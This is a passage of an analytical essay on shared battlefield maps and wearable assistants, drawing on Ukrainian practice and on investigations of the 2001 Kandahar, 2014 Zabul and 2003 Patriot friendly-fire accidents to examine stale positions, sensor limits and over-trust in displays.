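Ukrainian soldiers share maps mainly on ordinary phones, tablets and laptops. Delta, a defence ministry system, combines reports about the enemy on one map, while Kropyva, a tablet program, also helps artillery crews calculate their aim. Soldiers can therefore get many of the benefits of position sharing without a head-worn display.

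Headquarters have gained an even better view. In early 2022, drone crews recorded video on memory cards that were sometimes carried by hand to a computer, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*. Crews can now stream it live over satellite terminals, so a commander at headquarters may see an approaching enemy before the squad in the trench does.

Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post* (2024) describes a post whose commander calls himself Pip. When Russian infantry approach, Ukrainian soldiers in the trenches fire machine guns. The Russians lie down and stop paying attention to drones, which then attack them. The post helps the infantry and drone crews fight together, even though they may not see each other. This resembles the coordination Alberts and Hayes hoped for, except that a central post arranges it. Pip does not describe telling each infantryman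 what to do, so the case offers little support for Singer's prediction.

The same video would let a senior officer direct a squad by radio. Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem* warns, without reporting an incident, that better connections may convince senior commanders that they see enough to dictate tactics. The article draws its example from Svechin, an early twentieth-century Russian officer and military thinker, who received a written rebuke for actions his division commander approved of. The headquarters had written it mainly to protect itself in its dealings with another unit. Live video could strengthen that motive, because an officer who watched a failed attack without intervening can't claim he didn't know about it. Still, Singer's general, who ordered a strike based on live video, is a better-documented case of intervention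 than anything in these accounts from Ukraine.

Superiors ordered a company commander with the callsign Veter to reinforce a position that they said four soldiers were holding, Kyiv Independent reports. His men found only two, one of them wounded and unable to walk. Those soldiers' own commander was in radio contact with them but claimed not to know about their situation. The order came from above, as Singer would expect, but it was based on false information. A shared map might have shown two devices instead of four, but it could not have shown that one of the men couldn't walk. If their commander was hiding the losses, he could also have left them off the map.

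Russia's armed forces began in 2025 to link drone video, flight data and each pilot's results to personal identifiers, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. The records are meant for developing military software, but they would also let a distant superior compare pilots he has never met. That would give headquarters more control even if nobody interfered during a flight.

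Bad weather can interrupt drone video. In October and November 2025, rain and cloud limited Ukrainian drone flights around Pokrovsk. A senior Ukrainian officer said 30 to 40 Russians could then slip into the city at a time, compared with no more than ten otherwise, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk*. A squad that relies on warnings from headquarters then loses them when it most needs them, as in the earlier example of the captain's jammed video feed.

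Lessons from Ukraine may not apply to other wars. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* cautions against assuming that Ukrainian methods would suit NATO armies. In ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, the analyst Rob Lee describes infantry who stay underground for six months and a front line that consists largely of drone teams. Soldiers who rarely move have less need for a map that tracks their position, and the drone crew often sees more than they do, which favours decisions at headquarters. In an attack through a town, where walls hide soldiers from drones, the squad leader may know more. Iraq in 2003 is no better a guide, because US forces were advancing fast against a much weaker enemy.

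### How far a soldier may be from his symbol

A symbol shows where someone was when his device last sent a position. If he has since moved in a straight line at speed *v* for a time *t*, he is now a distance *vt* from the symbol. A soldier walking at 1.5 metres a second is 90 metres from a minute-old symbol. A vehicle driving at 10 metres a second is 3 kilometres from a five-minute-old one.

The viewer usually doesn't know which way the vehicle went, so it could be anywhere within 3 kilometres of its symbol, an area of about 28 square kilometres. If the symbol's age doubles, the area quadruples.

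The trackers of 2003 sent a new position every five minutes or after 800 metres, whichever came first. With a working link, the vehicle in the example would send one every 80 seconds and stay within about 800 metres of its symbol, apart from network delays. It would be 3 kilometres away only if updates failed for the full five minutes. The rule suited soldiers on foot much less well, because anyone moving slower than about 2.7 metres a second (800 metres divided by 300 seconds) had to wait for the five-minute update. A walking soldier with such a tracker could be 450 metres from his symbol even when everything worked. A tracker official told AFCEA, in *Keeping Track Of the Blue Force*, that the system could not be used to identify friend or foe because it did not share positions in real time.

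Errors can also add up. Suppose a captain's map shows two squads 200 metres apart, but both positions are a minute old and the squads are walking towards each other. If each has covered 90 metres since then, they are only 20 metres apart and may be about to mistake each other for the enemy.

The simplest remedy is to show the age of each position on the map, or to draw a circle around each symbol that grows until the next update. When a soldier asks a language model where second squad is, the answer should include the age of the position.

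### What the display shows when something fails

Combat can disrupt a shared map in several ways, and the most obvious failures are not always the most dangerous. The table shows what a wearer would typically see, though details depend on the design.

| What happens | What the wearer's display shows | Can the wearer tell? |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy jams satellite navigation | A warning, or the wearer's own symbol stuck in place | Usually, if he checks it while moving |
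| The enemy sends false navigation signals | The wearer's own symbol moving normally in the wrong place | Only by comparing the map with the ground or another sensor |
| The radio link fails | His own position correct, everyone else at their last positions | Only if the display shows the age of symbols or the state of the link |
| The enemy captures a comrade's device | An ordinary friendly symbol | No, unless someone reports the loss |
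| The battery runs out | Nothing | Yes, but others may see only a symbol that has stopped |
| The enemy locates his transmissions | A normal display | No |

Navigation satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away and their signals are very faint on the ground, so a small transmitter nearby can drown them out. False signals are worse than jamming because they produce a plausible position. If they shift a soldier's position by half a metre every second, it is wrong by 300 metres after ten minutes, although his symbol still moves on the map as he walks. His computer also uses this position to locate anything he marks, so a target he reports would be 300 metres off too. If the false signals affect the whole squad equally, the soldiers' symbols stay correctly spaced but are all in the wrong place relative to the buildings on the map. A soldier can check for this by standing at a recognisable crossroads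 and seeing whether the map shows him there. The software can also compare satellite positions with the wearer's steps and turns.

When a soldier's radio link fails, his symbol freezes on the map and looks the same as that of a soldier who has stopped to rest. Drone pilots can often tell when their link has failed. UNITED24 Media's *Drones Make War Deadlier* describes a Russian system that blocks the radio frequency carrying a drone's video, so the pilot's picture suddenly goes blank. Links can also fail without enemy interference. Kyiv Post's *‘Smarter, More Advanced, More Modern’* describes a "radio shadow" that weakens the signal as a drone flies lower. Some drones avoid both problems by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but that is hardly practical for soldiers running between houses, and cellars can also block their radios.

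An enemy who captures a device can see the map on it, and other users' maps may still mark the enemy's position as friendly. US forces could erase a tracker remotely in 2003, but only if someone noticed the loss and the erase command reached the device. An enemy who switched off its radio first could keep the stored data. A worn computer can reduce the damage by storing only the nearby part of the map and locking when someone takes it off.

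A missing symbol can also mislead people. Like the rifle-mounted aid's "unknown" reply, it does not identify an enemy. In simulations during a 2004 US Air Force exercise that Tisserand describes, pilots could see symbols for Army vehicles with trackers. They assumed that nearby vehicles without symbols were the most dangerous enemies, and attacked friendly vehicles. Attacks on friendly forces increased after the trackers were introduced.

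### Batteries and radio silence

Every added function uses power. Drone crews at a single Ukrainian position may keep 40 to 50 spare batteries, according to CEPA, but a patrol has to carry all its batteries. Suppose a worn computer, radio and display together draw 8 watts, and one battery holds 150 watt-hours. A 72-hour mission would use 576 watt-hours, or four batteries per soldier. If running a language model on the vest added 5 watts on average, the mission would use 936 watt-hours, or seven batteries per soldier. A squad of nine would then have to carry 27 extra batteries. Soldiers could save most of the extra weight by switching the model on only when they have a question.

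Transmitting also reveals where a soldier is. An enemy with two receivers can measure the signal's direction from each and locate the soldier near the point where the two lines cross. At 5 kilometres, an error of two degrees shifts a line by about 175 metres, which is accurate enough to tell a drone crew where to search. Some British users in 2003 worried about their trackers' emissions because they knew little about how the trackers transmitted, and may have used them less as a result. The danger is greater in Ukraine, where Russian drone units deliberately strike communication nodes and drone crews, according to Babel's *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*.

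Sending fewer updates makes a soldier harder to locate but makes the map less accurate. For someone walking at 1.5 metres a second, the trade-off looks like this:

| Device sends a position every | Greatest distance from symbol | Transmissions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 15 metres | 360 |
| 1 minute | 90 metres | 60 |
| 5 minutes | 450 metres | 12 |

Multiplying the last two columns always gives 5,400 metres, the distance he walks in an hour, so halving the number of transmissions on a fixed schedule doubles the greatest error. A device that transmits only after its wearer has moved 50 metres does better, sending about 108 positions an hour while he walks and none while he waits in ambush. But his comrades then can't tell whether he is waiting or his device has failed, so it should also send an occasional message to confirm that it still works.

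A squad can go further and only receive. It then sees everyone who is still transmitting, but its own position no longer updates on anyone else's map, including that of the artillery officer who needs to know where not to fire. Before going silent, the squad leader should agree on a route and times with the captain. The captain can't follow the squad on her map until it transmits again, so she has to leave decisions along the way to the squad leader.

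## Accident investigations: when soldiers believed the device

An outdated symbol can mislead a commander about where her own soldiers are. Similar misunderstandings led US forces to kill American and allied troops in 2001, 2003 and 2014. The devices involved were a handheld navigation receiver, the computer of an air-defence missile system and a bomber's sensor pod, not modern AI assistants. The accidents are still relevant because people died after users misread a display, and anyone who wears an assistant will also have to read a display.

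### A receiver that returned to its own position

On 5 December 2001, US Special Forces soldiers and Afghan fighters were fighting the Taliban north of Kandahar. An Air Force airman on the ground used a satellite navigation receiver to calculate target coordinates for a B-52 bomber. The account of what happened next comes from defence officials' statements to the press, so the evidence is weaker than for the later accidents.

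According to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002), a weak source, the airman had just calculated the target's position in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy jets. He then calculated it again in decimal degrees for the Air Force. The receiver's battery was low, so he replaced it. After a battery change, the receiver automatically displayed its own location. The Los Angeles Times article *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* reports that he did not re-enter the target and radioed the displayed coordinates to the aircraft.

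The 2,000-pound bomb hit a command post whose occupants included Hamid Karzai, soon to be Afghanistan's interim leader, according to Backspace's *Friendly fire deaths traced to dead battery* (2002). The US government's *Defense Department Report, December 5* states that the bomb killed three Americans and five Afghan fighters. An American at the position told PBS that it had fallen about two kilometres short.

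The display showed correct coordinates, but for the receiver instead of the target. Such a mistake is hard to spot in numbers because moving two kilometres north changes the latitude by only about 0.018 degrees, so the two positions could look almost the same. If StrategyPage is right about the change of format, the airman also couldn't compare the new figures digit by digit with those he had given the Navy. A map would have shown the target on top of his own team.

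### Strobes that the bomber could not see

The strike of 9 June 2014 is much better documented. U.S. Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014) draws on radio traffic, the aircraft's video and interviews. American and Afghan troops had searched a valley in Zabul province and were waiting for helicopters at three sites while a B-1B bomber circled overhead. A controller, an airman trained to direct air strikes, was with the ground commander, more than a kilometre from the group that came under fire.

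1. At 19:49 the controller reported that this group was under fire. Some of its members then climbed a nearby ridge to shoot from higher ground.
2. At 19:54 the bomber's crew saw muzzle flashes on the ridge, about 150 metres from the group's reported position. The controller told them that only friendly troops had infrared strobes, so anyone else there was an enemy.
3. At 20:00 he asked whether the crew could see any strobes. They answered "negative IR strobes".
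4. At 20:01 he requested the strike and said the nearest friendly troops were 300 metres west of the target. The group's last reported position was in fact about 140 metres southeast of it.
5. At 20:21, after three failed passes, the crew dropped two bombs. They killed five American soldiers and one Afghan soldier on the ridge.

At least one soldier on the ridge had a working strobe, and his comrades below could see it. But the strobes emit infrared light at 0.81 to 0.91 microns, while the bomber's Sniper pod detects markers only at 3.3 to 5.0 microns. The pilot also looked through night-vision goggles, which can detect strobes up to 7,000 metres away, but the bomber was more than 8,000 metres away.

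The crew's answer was therefore true, but it would have been the same with or without friends on the ridge. Suppose there is a probability *p* that friends are there, and the sensor detects their strobes with probability *d*. If it shows none, the probability that friends are there is

*p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*).

In an invented example where *p* is 10 percent, a negative answer from a sensor that detects 95 percent of strobes lowers the probability to about 0.6 percent. If the sensor can't detect any strobes, the same answer leaves the probability at 10 percent. A true answer can therefore make a soldier more certain than the evidence justifies.

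Other information could have exposed the mistake. A member of the command group heard by radio that soldiers had moved, but the news did not effectively reach the controller or the ground commander, according to Stars and Stripes' *Deaths were avoidable in Afghan 'friendly fire' incident*. The pod's screen still showed the group's earlier position, which contradicted the figure of 300 metres west, but nobody challenged the discrepancy. The crew sketched the positions on a card instead of entering them into their map software.

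Twenty minutes passed between the request and the bombs, so lack of time does not explain this. Six minutes after the request, someone asked the controller to confirm that friendly troops were still 300 metres west, and he did. The time did not help because people spent it repeating the claim and fixing problems with the weapons.

Aircrews, controllers and ground units widely but wrongly believed that the pod could detect strobes, and the relevant manuals did not address this limitation. About three minutes after the bombs fell, someone asked over the radio whether the sensor could detect strobes and was still told that it could.

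Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Poor Communications, JTAC's Mistake Led to Friendly Fire Deaths* quotes the investigating general's view that the accident was avoidable "had the team understood their system's capabilities" and followed standard procedure. A television report later raised the possibility that the pod was the real cause, according to *B-1 Bomber Crews Defend Sniper Pod After Friendly Fire Incident* (2018). The pod worked as built, so calling it defective would be misleading, but its users were not solely to blame, because their manuals left out the limitation. Twelve days after the strike, the military sent all aircrew a notice on what their equipment could identify, which it could have done years earlier.

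### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

According to MIT Technology Review, the Patriot system's computer tracks objects by radar, classifies them by their flight and other characteristics, and displays the results as icons. Like the rifle-mounted aid described earlier, it also sends a coded signal to which a friend's transponder should reply.

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that a Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent a coded request for identification and received no reply. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen in the Tornado.

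The computer applied its rules correctly, but the rules were too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and the descending Tornado matched them. Its transponder had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the cockpit did not display. The British inquiry concluded that a reply to the encrypted identification signal would have prevented the attack. A second, unencrypted method might also have helped, but the battery had not loaded the codes.

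Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities* gives three minutes, but that covers the whole period from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft. Even a short delay might have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have reclassified it as its path changed. The crew also had little chance to ask anyone else, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

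Hawley, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the accident to decisions made long before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the operators' training did not cover this. The official inquiries he quotes criticised "rote drills" and a culture of "trusting the system without question", which means the army had taught its crews automation bias. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

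On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, over central Iraq. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports the findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. The reports appeared to confirm each other and made everyone "increasingly confident". The second battery had detected the jet on its own, but two batteries that apply similar rules to the same flight path are likely to make the same mistake.

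False alarms were especially dangerous because coalition flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and 41,000 coalition aircraft flights. It concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than this war, and recommended giving operators more control.

More control helps only if operators can recognise an error. Hawley's team observed a later test of new Patriot software with a new coordination centre meant to give commanders a better picture. Attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", and the crews' training had again been inadequate.

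### Defaults and missing signals

The table sets out what people saw in each case and how they interpreted it.

| Accident | What the device showed | What users took it to mean | What was true | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandahar, 2001 | Coordinates | The target's position | The receiver had returned to its own position | Comparing the target with the team's position |
| Zabul, 2014 | No strobes | No friends on the ridge | The sensor could not detect strobes | Asking what the sensor could see, and comparing the reported positions |
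| Tornado, 2003 | A missile symbol and no coded reply | An enemy missile | A friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder | Coded identification, and a second opinion from headquarters |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Missile reports from two batteries | Confirmation | The same mistake made twice | Finding out whether the reports were independent |

In the first three cases, the same display could mean two very different things. The receiver showed coordinates the same way whether someone had chosen them or the device had filled them in. The pod's picture showed no strobes both when there were none and when the sensor couldn't see them. An aircraft that didn't reply could be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. In the Patriot cases, the software also mislabeled the aircraft.

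Designers can separate these situations on the display. After a restart, a receiver can leave the target blank until someone enters it. A sensor can show which markers it can detect. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended two measures that would let someone notice a transponder failure and act on it: the Tornado's cockpit should warn of every type of failure, and each aircraft should test its transponder with a control authority after take-off.

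### Would a worn assistant have prevented them?

A worn assistant could have prevented the 2001 accident with simple arithmetic. If it knows the wearer's position, it can calculate the distance to the target, and it should stop the message if that distance is zero. It can also convert between coordinate formats, so nobody has to calculate the position twice.

The assistant could repeat the error if it fills empty fields with default values. Suppose the software restarts and loses the target, and the soldier then says "same target again." A language model could insert the only position it has, the wearer's, and produce a well-formed request. In the Los Angeles Times account, a person read the coordinates aloud and so had at least a chance to notice the error. Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire* instead describes the receiver as transmitting the coordinates to the bomber, which would remove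 that chance. Sharing the target with the whole squad would spread the mistake to more displays, but it would also let nine people see a target symbol at their own position.

Position sharing might have saved the soldiers in Zabul. If each had carried a tracker, the controller could have seen friendly symbols on the ridge. But one soldier's radio battery was dead, another's transmit button was broken, and hills interrupted communications throughout the mission. If the trackers had failed too, the map might have kept showing the soldiers in the valley, giving the controller another reason to believe everyone on the ridge was an enemy.

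Software could also have warned that the target was close to the group's last reported position. The investigation describes targets within 300 metres of friendly troops as "danger close", which requires the ground commander's initials. Nobody declared danger close, although the crew had discussed it and drawn a 140-metre circle around the group's position. An extra warning might therefore not have been enough unless it had forced the crew to resolve the contradiction before dropping the bombs.

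Asking a language model whether the pod could detect strobes might have made things worse. The manuals did not mention the limitation and most users believed the opposite, so a model that relied on either could have confidently answered yes. Every unit that asked might have received the same wrong answer, although one update could have corrected it for all of them once the error was known. For questions like this, the assistant should use a tested list of which sensor detects which marker, and answer "not known" where the list has no entry.

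The Patriot crews sat at control stations, so a headset would have made little difference unless it brought them new information. A link to the wider air picture might have helped them identify the Tornado. An assistant that only displayed the computer's label more prominently, or read it aloud, would have repeated the error. Showing the reasons for the label, such as "flight path matches a missile, no coded reply, no data from headquarters", would have been more useful.

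The F/A-18 case shows that shared labels can be dangerous. In the earlier example of a headset scanning a market, a flagged person had a 27 percent chance of being hostile. A flag from a second, independent detector of the same quality would raise that chance to about 87 percent. But if the second headset only copies the first, or always makes the same mistakes, the chance stays at 27 percent. A squad's displays should therefore show how many independent observations support a label, not how many devices display it.

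### What accident reports cannot show

Investigators usually start with an accident and work backwards, so their reports do not show how often the same mistake was harmless. Other airmen may have changed a device's battery, seen the wrong coordinates and corrected them. Many crews believed that the Sniper pod could see strobes, so some had probably relied on it before without hitting anyone. A near miss may become known only if it leaves damage. *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes a third Patriot incident in 2003, in which a missile battery's radar locked on to a US F-16 and the pilot fired first, disabling the missile battery. The shot injured no US soldiers.

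An accident is weak evidence of how risky a device is unless we know how often the device was used. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion, two of which hit friendly aircraft. That rate of 18 percent matters to a crew deciding whether to believe a missile symbol. A pilot estimating the risk of a flight would instead use the rate per flight, which was one shootdown per 20,500 over 41,000 flights, although not every flight passed near a Patriot battery.

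The reports also leave out most of the lives the devices saved. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and that none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Nobody can know how many people those missiles would otherwise have killed. Satellite-guided bombs may also have prevented many accidents. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2014) claims that strikes on friendly troops have become rare since these bombs were introduced, but credits better procedures as well as the technology. An army that gave up satellite receivers because of the 2001 accident might have killed more of its own soldiers with less accurate bombs.

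Even a careful investigation can't fully separate the causes. US Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to its failed transponder and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and that Patriot's broad criteria and the American rules for opening fire also contributed. Both accounts fit the facts but suggest different remedies. Secrecy makes it harder to judge between such accounts. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18 and blacked out the recommendations in the Zabul report.
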